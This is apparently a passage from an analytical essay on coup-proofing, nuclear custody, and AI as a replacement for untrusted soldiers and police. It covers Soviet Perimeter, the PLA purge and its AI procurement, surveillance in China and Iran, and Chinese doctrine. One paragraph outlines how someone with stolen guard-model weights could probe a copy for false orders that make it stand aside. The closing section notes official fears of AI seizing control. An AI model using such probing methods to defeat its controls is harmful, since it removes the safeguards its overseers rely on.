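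Kramer (1991) wrote in *Warheads and Soviet Chaos* that the coup had increased Western fears about who could order a launch. The plotters showed no sign of wanting to fire nuclear weapons, which would have been useless against the crowds outside the Russian parliament. They needed soldiers and KGB troops to storm the building, but those forces held back, and the coup collapsed on 21 August. The commander of the strategic missile forces reportedly sent mobile missiles back to their bases during the crisis. The officers' choices and the plotters' aims kept the weapons safe at least as much as custody did.

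Soviet weapons were probably in more danger far from Moscow. A chapter by Nikolai Sokov, a nuclear policy specialist, covers several occasions between 1990 and 1992 when the authorities nearly lost control of weapons or materials, according to a summary by VCDNP. The book containing it, *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013), describes shots fired at a crowd that wanted to rush a plane loaded with nuclear weapons. Bunn's *Beyond Crises* adds that soldiers used cannon fire to dig a trench in a runway. These guards faced people outside the chain of command.

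Pakistan shows that a coup can succeed in a nuclear state without any struggle over the weapons. General Pervez Musharraf overthrew the civilian government in October 1999, seventeen months after the country's first nuclear tests. The army already controlled the weapons, so he had no custodian to overcome. Military custody did not create the risk of coups, since the army had overthrown governments long before Pakistan had a bomb.

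### Perimeter and the crew in the bunker

Soviet leaders worried that an enemy would kill them before they could order retaliation. Perimeter, a system completed in the mid-1980s, was meant to get the order through anyway. It used missiles that would fly over the country and transmit launch commands to the silos, bypassing every level of command in between. Its designers were concerned with American missiles, though a ruler who distrusted his generals might also find that bypass attractive.

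Perimeter could act only if the leadership had already sent the preliminary command. According to Thompson's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), the system, once switched on, used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected any and could not reach the General Staff, authority to launch passed to the people on duty in a deep bunker. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on command systems, visited these bunkers in the early 1980s (West Hawaii Today, 2012). A handful of duty officers would have had to decide whether to launch.

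RAND calls the system automated and says it could allow a launch without oversight. Podvig's account is more convincing because he draws on Soviet documents. They show that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which would be switched on during a crisis after a warning to the enemy. The idea did not get enough support from the leadership, and the system never operated that way. Podvig adds that outsiders do not know how much freedom the duty officers had.

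The documents do not fully explain why the leaders wanted people in the bunker, but Soviet planning suggests one reason. The leaders might have chosen not to retaliate after a single explosion, because it could have been an accident, and a machine with fixed conditions could not make that judgment. Soviet warning systems were also fallible. On 26 September 1983, satellites reported several missiles coming from the United States, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Thompson reports that Perimeter as a whole had a different advantage, because knowing that retaliation was certain would discourage a nervous leader from launching too soon.

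The Soviet Union could have fully automated Perimeter but chose not to, which is useful evidence about whether autocrats will hand their most important decisions to machines. It is weaker evidence about coups. A false alarm could have destroyed the Soviet Union, whereas a ruler might suffer little if a robot wrongly fired on a crowd. Perimeter's crew also had no ruler left to betray, since the system would reach them only if the leaders were dead or cut off. A leader who rejected full automation for nuclear retaliation might therefore still want fully automated guards.

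### Do weakened armies make rulers want special weapons?

Saddam Hussein feared that a larger army would endanger him from within, but he was losing ground to Iran. He ordered his forces to use chemical weapons, which made up for some of their weakness. Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016) argue that coup-proofed rulers who face foreign threats look for substitutes for a stronger army, either by seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or by allying with stronger countries.

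They tested this on data covering the whole world from 1970 to 2001. To measure how far a ruler had divided his forces, they used an "effective number" of ground forces, which takes account of size as well as how many there are. If *s* is each force's share of the troops, the usual formula is

N = 1/(s₁² + s₂² + …)

A country with two equal forces scores 2. If one force has 90 percent of the troops, the country scores only about 1.2, because the smaller force is a weak counterweight. A second measure of coup-proofing was whether rulers filled their armies with people from favoured ethnic groups. The test of which countries seek a type of weapon excluded a country while it had that type.

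As predicted, coup-proofed regimes were more likely to seek unconventional weapons and to form alliances. The study's notes also put the predicted probability of having nuclear weapons at 98.4 percent under a minority regime and 42.6 percent otherwise. These figures describe a hypothetical country and can't be averages across real ones, because very few countries have nuclear weapons. Apartheid South Africa, one of the few minority regimes to build a bomb, may account for much of the gap.

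Secret weapons programmes are hard to count. Brown and his co-authors argue that undetected programmes would make a real relationship harder to see rather than create a false one. That is true only if foreign intelligence agencies miss programmes about as often in coup-proofed countries as elsewhere, and they may have watched regimes such as Saddam's more closely. The study also combines weapons that differ greatly in cost and use, so its findings about chemical weapons may not apply to nuclear ones. The basic pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is only a correlation.

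If it holds, military AI could become another such substitute. But warheads strengthen a ruler against foreign enemies without giving any officer more troops near the palace. AI that runs drones and armed robots would be useful both against foreign enemies and in a coup, so the ruler would have more reason to worry about who controls it.

### Split keys, separate guards and copies

If a ruler wants several officials to approve each order or change to his AI guard, software can enforce this by splitting a secret key so that, for example, any two of three people can use it but one alone learns nothing about it. Choosing how many people must approve involves the same trade-off as Feaver's always/never problem.

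Suppose each of three keyholders has a 10 percent chance of joining a plot, and a 10 percent chance of being out of reach on a different night, when the ruler needs the guard. These numbers are invented. The example also assumes that the keyholders act independently, whereas the head of the KGB and the defence minister joined the same plot in 1991.

| Keys needed | Plotters have enough keys | Ruler cannot find enough keyholders |
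|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Separate guards could also be used for AI. One force could protect the data centres without being able to give the system orders, while another group runs it without being able to remove equipment. Central storage is practical for computing power too. Large numbers of advanced chips are bulky and need a lot of electricity, so a general would find it hard to assemble a secret data centre.

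The model itself is much harder to lock up. Its weights, the numbers produced in training that determine how it behaves, fit on a few disks. An inspector can detect a stolen warhead by counting those that remain, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so the custodian may never learn of the theft. France could remove the danger at Reggane by exploding its only device there, but a ruler who deleted his model would have to be certain that no copy existed. For some purposes a plotter would not need to steal a model, because he could download a capable public one.

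A plotter who stole the AI guard's weights could test thousands of false orders and misleading signals on his copy until he found one that made it stand aside, then use the same trick on the real guard. Nobody can practise on a warhead in this way. The theft would therefore be dangerous even if he never used the copy for anything else. The copy would not put him in command of the ruler's robots, which would still need valid orders, and he could not run it on a large scale without enough chips.

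An AI guard also has to be on duty every day, unlike a warhead, which can stay in storage for decades. Once the guard's software is running in thousands of drones and robots, maintenance crews have physical access to it, much as Soviet missile crews had access to warheads after specialists had armed their missiles. The ruler could fit the machines with locks that open only after a fresh code from the centre. American nuclear weapons have had such locks since the 1960s, and Soviet ones got them later.

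The ruler would have to decide what the AI guard does if his codes stop coming. A Carnegie Endowment chapter on cyber warfare draws a comparison with nuclear weapons and suggests that cyber defenders may need advance permission to act because attacks move so fast. If the guard shuts down when it loses contact, plotters can disable it by cutting the ruler's telephone lines, as they cut Gorbachev's. If it keeps operating, he has to rely on its judgement, whereas Soviet leaders preferred to rely on the judgement of officers in a bunker.

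## China's purged army and its turn to AI

Xi Jinping has removed most of the top generals in China's military, and the military is buying AI to help the officers who remain. If rulers who distrust their officers turn to AI, China is a good place to look for evidence of it.

Xi commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA) through the Central Military Commission, which had seven members in 2022. Only he and one general remain. The dates in the table come from The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026).

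| Member in 2022 | Role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Still in office |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice chairman | Under investigation from January 2026, expelled in September |
| He Weidong | Vice chairman | Expelled in October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Later defence minister | Vanished from public view in August 2023, expelled in June 2024 |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Expelled in October 2025 |
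| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Under investigation from January 2026, expelled in September |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline inspection | Vice chairman since October 2025 |

Zhang Youxia had long seemed to be Xi's closest military ally. He and Liu were also the only commission members with combat experience (Hindustan Times, *Xi ally among 2 Chinese military generals expelled over ‘disloyalty’ and corruption*), which they had gained against Vietnam decades earlier. The party accused them of disloyalty, of taking very large sums and of forming "cliques and factions" (The Straits Times, *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption*). No public evidence shows that the two men were plotting a coup, though a ruler who feared one would worry most about the factions. Another theory is that they had clashed with Xi over how fast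 the army could modernise (Lim, 2026, *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*).

The purge reaches far below the commission. According to the Tribune's *Xi attempts to restore order in the PLA* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, has counted 101 senior officers removed since 2022, and the removals affected 52 percent of leadership positions. In July 2026 Xi promoted the commander of the air force and the new head of the army's anti-corruption body to full general, bringing the number of active full generals to six.

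In August, full generals led only two of the army's five regional commands, the Central, which defends Beijing, and the Eastern, which faces Taiwan. These two probably matter most for Xi's own safety and for a war. Officers wearing the insignia of the other three appeared at a party meeting in October, but the government had not announced their appointments, according to UA.News' *Likely new PLA theatre chiefs spotted at China’s plenum*.

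Lim, a professor of international relations in Japan, argued in August that Xi could refill the commission at a single meeting of the party's Central Committee. Because Xi had not done so, Lim thought he was willing to tolerate the vacancies. The committee met from 26 to 29 October and promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, according to Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*. The commission still had only two members afterwards, Xi and Zhang, who made his career investigating other officers. This supports Lim's reading, although Xi may be waiting until the party congress in late 2027 to fill the seats.

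### How an AI adviser could make up for a lost general

In *China's AI Arsenal*, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), write that China's leaders don't trust the army's chain of command and fear it could not keep up in a fast-moving war. The leaders might therefore turn to decision aids, software that collects information, predicts what an enemy will do and suggests options. The researchers state the distrust as a fact, but say only that the army "may be tempted" to use such aids in place of weak and inexperienced officers.

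Their claim is mainly about officers' competence, but it also matters for coups. An aid could ease the trade-off between loyalty and competence by making loyal but inexperienced officers good enough to use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an able general makes the right decision 80 percent of the time and a loyal one 60 percent, and that an aid raises these figures to 85 and 75. Choosing the loyal general would then reduce the share of right decisions by 10 percentage points instead of 20, so Xi would lose less competence by purging able generals.

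But an officer with a decision aid can still disobey. He commands his troops, can ignore the software's advice, and might even use the software to plan a coup if nobody in Beijing can see what he asks it. Buying decision aids is therefore a much smaller step than replacing soldiers with machines.

### What the army has asked companies to build

A more detailed study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, each describing a product or service and inviting companies to bid. The researchers used keywords and a language model to pick these requests out of a larger set of procurement documents, and the model also translated them. They then read a large share themselves, looking for requests about command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting.

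Several requests are for decision aids, including software to predict how certain types of events will unfold and to help plan responses to major events at home and abroad. Another request describes a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. This would let a few trusted people direct a force that now needs many, which is closer to what a coup-proofing ruler would want than advice for a general, though it would also be useful in any large air battle.

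The army also wants to find ships and submarines, track satellites, detect intruders on its networks, and make and detect deepfakes, which are realistic but fake images, video or sound. Most of the projects are small, and many are due within three to six months, so the army seems to be trying many ideas to see which work. The researchers found no requests for major weapons.

Some requests are for surveillance, possibly of the army's own people. One asks for a tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people. Another asks for "scoring of and early warning about personnel" based on the risky websites they have joined, including gambling, loan and pornography sites that could expose them to blackmail. Probasco and colleagues cannot tell whether the targets are soldiers, civilians or both. If they are soldiers, these requests are better evidence of distrust than the decision aids are.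 But most armies would want to know about an officer with gambling debts, since he could sell secrets to a foreign spy as easily as he could join a plot.

The requests show what the army wanted but not why. An officer who orders a planning tool has no reason to write that his superiors distrust him. The study suggests that the army may want decision aids because it doubts its officers' judgement, but it bases this on an article Bresnick published in December 2024, not on the requests.

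The sample also contains no classified documents, where a ruler would probably put plans for guarding himself. The study mostly leaves out robots and autonomous vehicles, the machines most likely to replace soldiers, and does not report whether any product worked or entered service. It does not count requests by purpose, so readers can't tell whether decision aids make up a large share. Outsiders can't easily check the findings, because the requests are no longer online and the study does not identify them individually.

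The dates also fit poorly with the substitution claim. The army published these requests before the party expelled He Weidong and Miao Hua, and more than a year before the investigation of Zhang Youxia and Liu became public, so the requests can't be a response to those losses. Xi may have distrusted his officers long before he removed them, but a 2017 government plan had already called for the army to use AI to support command.

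### What the army's own newspaper says

Lim searched more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 in the *People's Liberation Army Daily*, the commission's official newspaper, and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control. He then used keywords to find those that explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander. He found 45 from 2018 and 153 from 2025.

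Lim presents this 3.4-fold increase as a sign that the newspaper insists on human command more and more often. But the newspaper also publishes far more about AI. Articles that mention AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share that insist on the commander's authority rose only from 4.7 to 6.1 percent. Articles that link AI to command are a fairer comparison, because only these are likely to discuss who decides. Lim says their number roughly tripled, which would make the share that insist on human command only about 13 percent higher than before. Because the tripling is approximate, that share may hardly have changed.

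His figures are better evidence that the newspaper kept to its position as interest in AI grew. It already argued in 2018 that people remain the leading factor in war, so the message can't be a reaction to the recent purges, which came much later.

The newspaper argues that humans must stay in command because only a person can bear responsibility for war. Operational arguments like this one outnumber arguments about party control by well over 20 to one. But Xi can also punish a commander who bears responsibility, which he could not do to a machine. So a ruler who distrusts his generals might still want one in charge of the machines, to have someone to blame.

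Lim infers that if Xi is using AI to make up for weak commanders, he is imposing this on an army that has publicly taken the opposite view. That is hard to establish from this newspaper, because it belongs to the commission that Xi chairs and prints nothing without authorisation. Xi may not have decided to replace anyone's judgement with AI, or he may be letting the newspaper reassure officers while he buys the software. The articles show what the army is allowed to say about AI, which could be quite different from how it uses AI.

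### Frightened officers and false reports

Lim's second argument is a stronger objection to the idea that AI can make up for a purge. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to report what his remaining superiors want to hear. Some decision aids rely on such reports, including records of equipment, supplies, personnel and training. The leadership then receives the officer's false report in the form of a calculation, which it may trust more than the report itself.

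Suppose 60 of a brigade's 100 vehicles work, but its commander reports that 90 do. A planning aid set to use only brigades with at least 80 working vehicles would choose this one for an attack. If engineers later train a new model on the same records, it will also learn the wrong relationship between what a brigade reports and what it can do.

The leadership knows that officers make false reports. Disciplinary rules the commission issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". The newspaper mentioned data fabrication six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. It discussed the data that AI needs in 77 articles in 2025, up from nine in 2018. One article warns that a model trained on a skewed sample could direct fire at less important targets.

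Lim found no article saying that fear of the purge might corrupt the data used for military AI. He suggests that either the army hasn't noticed the problem or nobody can print it, since the article would be blaming Xi's own campaign. The second explanation seems more likely, given how much the newspaper writes about the purge and military AI separately. Even if officers have noticed the problem, they will find it harder to fix if they cannot discuss it openly.

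The argument is plausible, but Lim has not shown that the purge increased false reporting. The newspaper's extra mentions of fabricated data could mean that officers are lying more or that inspectors are looking harder. The purge might even reduce some kinds of lying, if officers fear the inspectors more than the consequences of reporting bad news. There is also no public evidence of a Chinese decision aid that failed because of a false report.

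AI that works mainly from sensors should suffer much less from false reports. Submarine detection uses sound recordings and ship detection uses satellite images, so an officer who exaggerates his brigade's readiness does not affect either. But Bresnick and colleagues note that the PLA lacks much of the data it needs to train these systems, such as the electromagnetic signatures of foreign radars and weapons, partly because it has little combat experience.

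Xi could try to use sensors to check his own army as well. A satellite could count all 100 of the brigade's vehicles but would not show that 40 of them don't start. To detect that, he would need sensors in the engines, installed and maintained by people who would not help the commander cheat. Glushkov offered Soviet planners a similar way to bypass the factory managers' reports, but the ministries that depended on those reports resisted it.

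### Is China simply trying to match the United States?

China would have good reasons to buy military AI even if Xi trusted every general. It expects it might have to fight the United States over Taiwan, where American submarines and satellites would be among its biggest problems. In the requests in the CSET study, China repeatedly seeks ways to find or counter them. Many of the requests also resemble American projects, including one to buy thousands of cheap drones and another to connect the sensors and weapons of all the armed services.

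The use of decision aids doesn't clearly set China apart from other countries either. The American armed forces have the Maven system, and Israel and Ukraine use comparable software. Bresnick and colleagues do see a difference in emphasis, since the PLA also wants systems that follow international news, assess foreign populations' political views and predict unrest. This could mean that China's leaders want more help with political judgements, but it doesn't show that they distrust their officers. China also hasn't fought a major war for decades, so a leader who fully trusted his officers' loyalty might still want software to help them because they lack experience.

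Rivalry with the United States therefore explains most of what the army is known to be buying, and doubts about officers' competence may explain some of its interest in decision aids. There is much less evidence that Xi wants AI because he fears a coup. The motives can also combine. Brown, Fariss and McMahon found that rulers who coup-proof their armies and have foreign enemies tend to look for substitutes for a stronger army, and Xi has purged his army while preparing it for a possible war.

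Xi's purge has also reached the people who make weapons. In October the party confirmed the expulsion of, among others, the former heads of state companies that build missiles, ships and nuclear equipment, according to The Tribune's *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's purge deepens*. If Xi wanted machines because he could not trust his generals, he would have to buy them from an industry whose leaders he has also found untrustworthy. The army has been inviting private companies to bid for AI work, which might reduce this dependence, but CSET's researchers attribute the invitations to the state companies' difficulties with the technology.

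### Which evidence would reveal the motive?

Knowing which units receive autonomous weapons first would help show why Xi wants them. If they go to the navy's submarine hunters and the drone units facing Taiwan, he is probably thinking about the United States. If they go early to the troops who guard Beijing and the party leadership, he is more likely to be worried about a coup, since those troops would matter most in a coup and have less to do in a war at sea.

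Who can override the machines would reveal even more. An enemy such as the United States would try to jam Chinese communications, so a leader preparing for that war would want local commanders to be able to keep their drones fighting after losing contact with Beijing. A leader who feared his commanders would want the drones to stop, or to accept new orders only from Beijing. The newspaper's insistence on human command fits either case, because an order from Xi's office is also a human decision. Army rules that let Beijing block a local commander's orders to his drones, but gave him no way to act without Beijing, would be strong evidence of distrust.

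Researchers could also compare requests from the same command before and after it lost its leader. The party has expelled the former commanders of the Northern and Western commands. If those two commands began to order many more decision aids under their new leaders than the Central or Eastern commands did, that would support the substitution claim. If demand rose equally everywhere, competition with the United States would be the better explanation. This comparison would need requests from 2025 and 2026 and the names of the units that issued them.

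## Surveillance AI and the police who must still act on it

Chinese police were buying facial-recognition software years before the army published its requests for decision aids. Policing is therefore a better guide than the army to how far AI has already reduced a ruler's dependence on people who might disobey him.

### What facial recognition did to unrest in China

The most thorough evidence comes from before chatbots were widely used. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, searched nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 in which public security bodies bought from facial-recognition companies. They compared these contracts, by prefecture and quarter, with 9,267 protests, demands and threats recorded in a database of news reports between 2014 and 2020.

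Police responded to unrest by buying more software. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a figure varies, police software purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to check whether the unrest had caused the purchases. When there are protests elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm in a prefecture affects whether people protest there too, but it has little to do with the police's existing plans to buy software. This method gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

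It is hard to tell whether facial recognition software reduces unrest, because police buy most of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually brings unrest, and tested whether it brought less where the police already had more of the software. An increase of one standard deviation in the software reduced the weather's effect on unrest by a quarter. Software and cameras together reduced it by about half, while cameras alone made no detectable difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference either, so the result probably isn't just a sign of better-run cities.

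A year after buying surveillance AI, police departments hired fewer people, and more of their recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. This is the most direct evidence that AI has replaced some enforcers, though mainly those who watch and search.

The estimate for software alone is only borderline statistically significant. The purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so some other characteristic of the prefectures that bought most could explain part of the effect. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

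Newer evidence is less favourable to the software. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, point out that recorded protests in China have kept rising as surveillance has grown. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since there might have been more protests without the software. But they add that the party still relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations to control people. They expect AI to make more difference in countries only now becoming autocracies, which can buy a surveillance system without first taking decades to build such a network.

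It is also unclear whether AI has saved China money. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, by the Hong Kong democracy activist Law (2026), cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan on keeping domestic order in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1.19 trillion. Law finds no clear sign that AI has reduced these costs much, partly because people still review what the software flags.

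### Ten threats in a million people

Facial recognition works best when the police already know whom they are looking for. Predicting which unknown citizen will cause trouble is much harder. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this difficulty "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A system that predicts danger flags people who score above a threshold, and lowering that threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people.

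In one example, a system screens a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it correctly classifies 99 percent of the threats and 99 percent of the innocents, it flags about ten threats and 10,000 innocents, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. If an officer needs a day to check each of them, this single screening will occupy about 45 officers for a year.

The ruler can raise the threshold. The first row of the table uses their example, and the numbers in the other two are invented.

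| Threshold | Threats flagged | Threats missed | Innocents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Medium | 7 | 3 | 1,000 |
| High | 4 | 6 | 100 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI cannot remove this dilemma, but that is true only in the sense that no system is perfect. A system that was right 99.99 percent of the time would flag about 100 innocent people instead of 10,000. Adding a second test that was 99 percent accurate would also cut the number to about 100 if the two tests made independent mistakes, though two programs that read the same phone records would often make the same mistakes. AI agents could also do much of the checking by reading suspects' messages.

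Some rulers don't much mind flagging innocent people. In one week of June 2017, a policing system in the Chinese region of Xinjiang flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious, according to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. In this case the software gave the police more work, and the authorities sent 15,683 of those flagged to "education and training" camps. The authorities could detain so many people because most of the victims were Uyghurs, a minority, and because the region had been recruiting police on a huge scale.

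Human checks may also be weaker than they look. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems, including the one in Xinjiang and Russia's Sfera. It finds that human oversight is ineffective when the people using a system do not follow the rules for it, in democracies as well as autocracies. An officer who approves every alert gets through the queue quickly but leaves the ruler relying on the software's unchecked alerts.

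### How censorship weakens the censor's software

A more accurate system would need many examples of what opponents say and do, but repression makes these scarce. Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. In an experiment using Chinese censorship data, Yang found that the AI censored less accurately as repression increased, and least accurately during political crises.

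Collecting more of the same data did not easily solve the problem. Material from freer countries helped, so in Yang's account dissidents abroad may be unintentionally training the censors. Law thinks this help is limited, because people in China use puns and slang that rarely appear on foreign platforms. He advises Chinese users of those platforms to write plainly, so that the censors learn less coded language from them.

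Even before AI, autocrats had trouble finding out what people really think. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) explains that some regimes secretly run opinion polls or set up petition systems because they have frightened people out of speaking openly. A model trained on public posts has the same problem, because it learns mainly what people dare to write.

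Yang's experiment is about censoring text, so its results may apply less to other kinds of surveillance. People's faces look the same whether or not they are loyal, and people who are careful about what they say still have to make phone calls and travel. The problem is probably most serious for software that has to recognise a new slogan or a new form of protest, such as the blank sheets of paper that demonstrators held up in several Chinese cities in November 2022.

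### From seeing to enforcing

Even a surveillance system that made no mistakes would only identify people for the ruler to punish. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that surveillance is not enforcement, because a regime still needs people to carry out its threats, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey.

Suppose the police in a hypothetical city can arrest 300 people a night. If cameras identify 8,000 protesters instead of 1,000, the police can choose whom to arrest more carefully, but they can still arrest only 300. If half the officers stay home, the rest will arrest about 150, however good the cameras are. Better surveillance can therefore make a ruler more concerned about his police, because more of what he could do now depends on them.

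Lian's argument applies least to punishments that software can carry out itself. In September 2025 a microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes a user of the Chinese messaging app WeChat who joked to a colleague about immortality. The message vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague, and no police officer had to visit either of them. Companies sell such tools. *AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025), which shares its title with the earlier study, examines one on the Chinese market. Mistakes also do little harm here. The political scientist Jennifer Pan told Truex that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek deleted her questions about visiting the Great Wall once the conversation reached Mao Zedong.

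AI can also make the remaining police work easier. In Leipzig in 1989, the security forces faced more than 70,000 people, and their commanders gave up. With facial recognition they could have let the marchers go home and arrested the organisers one at a time over the following weeks, though this works only if the ruler can safely wait. Such arrests take fewer men, and an officer may find it easier to arrest one person at home than to charge a crowd that might include his neighbours.

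### Iran in January 2026

After the protests of 2022, Iran's rulers installed AI-driven street cameras to find women who broke the dress code. On 28 December 2025, shopkeepers at Tehran's Grand Bazaar began protesting about the falling currency, and the protests spread to all 31 provinces. On 8 January the authorities cut off the internet, and security forces put down the protests over that day and the next. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived because of live ammunition and foreign Shia militias rather than its technology.

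Nobody has established how many people died. Iran's government reported 3,117 deaths and said most were civilians and security forces killed by "terrorists", according to Anews' *Death toll in Irans recent unrest surpasses 7,000, says US rights group* (2026). The US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA) counted more than twice as many. HRANA checks each death through activists in Iran and has been accurate in the past, according to an Associated Press report carried by TRT World, *At least 6,126 killed in Iran protest crackdown, activists say* (2026). The Associated Press could not verify the toll itself and notes that Iran has undercounted such deaths before. The Greek site Liberal.gr cites figures from Iran Human Rights, a group in Norway. The highest estimates appear in The Jerusalem Post's *Iranians testify about regime murders of loved ones in Jan. massacres*.

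| Who gives the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian government, 21 January | 3,117 |
| Iran Human Rights, by 22 January | At least 3,428, possibly more than 20,000 |
| HRANA, 27 January | At least 6,126 |
| HRANA, 11 February | 7,002, including 214 security personnel, with 11,730 more cases under review |
| Anastasopoulos and Lian, April | Possibly more than 30,000 |
| Estimates in The Jerusalem Post | 35,000 to 40,000 |

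Even if every case under review were another death, HRANA's total would be nearly 19,000, far below the highest estimates. It is safe to say thousands died, but the larger totals need better evidence.

Iran's experience supports half of Lian's argument. The cameras neither prevented nor ended the protests, so the regime needed armed men, but enough of those men obeyed. The use of foreign militias might mean that the leaders doubted their own forces, or only that they wanted more men. Iran is also a limited test, because it had bought many of its cameras to police women's clothing. Cutting off the internet may even have deprived its surveillance software of messages to analyze.

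Police work continued long after the shooting. HRANA had counted 52,941 detentions by February. In September Iran's police chief, Ahmadreza Radan, put the number of arrests so far at 6,000, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran police chief says 6,000 people arrested so far over January protests* (2026). He may have counted only his own force's arrests. Surveillance could have helped find these people, but neither figure is evidence of how the police identified them.

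### Software that watches the enforcers

A ruler who still needs police can use AI to check whether they are doing their job. Molly Roberts thinks machines may ease this principal-agent problem, because a ruler who sees the camera footage himself no longer has to take the local police chief's word.

The police chief's own office usually runs the surveillance cameras. During a banking scandal in the Chinese province of Henan in 2022, local officials reportedly stopped depositors from traveling there to protest by turning their Covid health codes red, using a system the central government had built up to control an epidemic. Angry citizens exposed the abuse, and five officials were punished after the public outcry. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that officials may suppress alerts when their superiors want calm and inflate them when their superiors want vigilance.

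Some surveillance systems also monitor the officials who use them. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app that officials used with the Xinjiang policing system and reported in 2019 that the app scored them on how well they carried out their tasks. Their superiors could assign investigations through the app and see who had not completed them. This makes shirking harder, but it also rewards officials for finding suspects, whether or not the suspects are guilty.

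China has also tried using AI to catch corrupt officials. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that a system called Zero Trust, on trial in 30 counties and cities, had helped catch 8,721 officials since 2012 by looking for signs such as unusual property transfers, but some local governments had switched it off. The Soviet ministries had similarly resisted Glushkov's computer network. In both cases, the people whom the system would have exposed had a say in whether to use it.

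Surveillance AI does less to stop open disobedience. With it, Erich Honecker could have learned at once in 1989 that half of Leipzig's factory militiamen were missing, but he would still have needed other men to bring them in. Filming the police could make them more loyal or less. An officer filmed shooting protesters has reason to fear the next government and defend the current one, but an officer who has not yet fired may hold back because there would be proof.

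AI may be more useful for finding plotters than for finding protesters, because the ruler has far fewer people to search. Suppose 2,000 officers command troops near the capital and two of them are planning a coup. Software that is right 99 percent of the time would flag both plotters and about 20 innocent officers. A small team could investigate all 22. About one in eleven of those flagged would be guilty, compared with one in a thousand of those flagged in the search for dissidents.

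The software would probably not be that accurate at detecting coup plots, since there are few for it to learn from and officers know how to keep quiet. False alarms about officers would also be more dangerous than false alarms about civilians, because an innocent general who learns that he is under suspicion has troops and may decide that a coup is safer than waiting for the investigators.

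## What Chinese and Russian official doctrine says AI threatens

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, warns in its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) that AI may one day try to "seize control from humans". This is the last of the 26 risks it lists, just after the risk that AI will change people's views on work, having children and education. Russian leaders have said much less about this risk. Most of what the two governments have published about the dangers of AI concerns foreigners who could use it to influence the public or citizens who could use it to organise.

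### Where political security ranks

Xi Jinping introduced his "holistic national security" concept in April 2014, at the first meeting of the National Security Commission, which he chairs. The concept treats almost every field of government as a matter of national security. Xi first listed eleven fields, from the army to ecology, and official lists have since grown to about twenty, including AI.

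Xi's formula ranks these fields. It makes the people's security the purpose of the whole effort, political security its root and economic security its base, with military, cultural and social security supporting the rest. China's 2015 National Security Law repeats the formula. Political security means the security of Communist Party rule and of the political system, so the formula ranks the party's hold on power above the military defence of the country.

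In May 2023 the commission called for efforts both to safeguard political security and to improve the security governance of AI. Elon Musk's warning about superintelligence is unlikely to explain the wording, because he arrived in Beijing on the day the commission published it.

AI could threaten party rule by helping people oppose it or by taking power itself. The table shows which of these dangers the main Chinese texts cover.

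| Text | Legal force | Threat named | Main duty | AI acting on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm rules, March 2022 | Binding | Services that can affect "public opinion" or "social mobilization" | File details with the regulator | Not mentioned |
| Generative AI measures, August 2023 | Binding | Content that incites subversion | Stop it, retrain the model, report it | Not mentioned |
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Advice | 26 risks, including to "ideological security" | Filter training data, check outputs | Last on the list |
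| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | Instruction to officials | "Unprecedented" risks | Build monitoring, warning and emergency systems | Implied at most |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Advice | Nearly 30 risks | Leave final decisions to humans | A principle of its own |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Government policy | "Operational loss of control", among others | Detect and block improper behaviour | Named directly |
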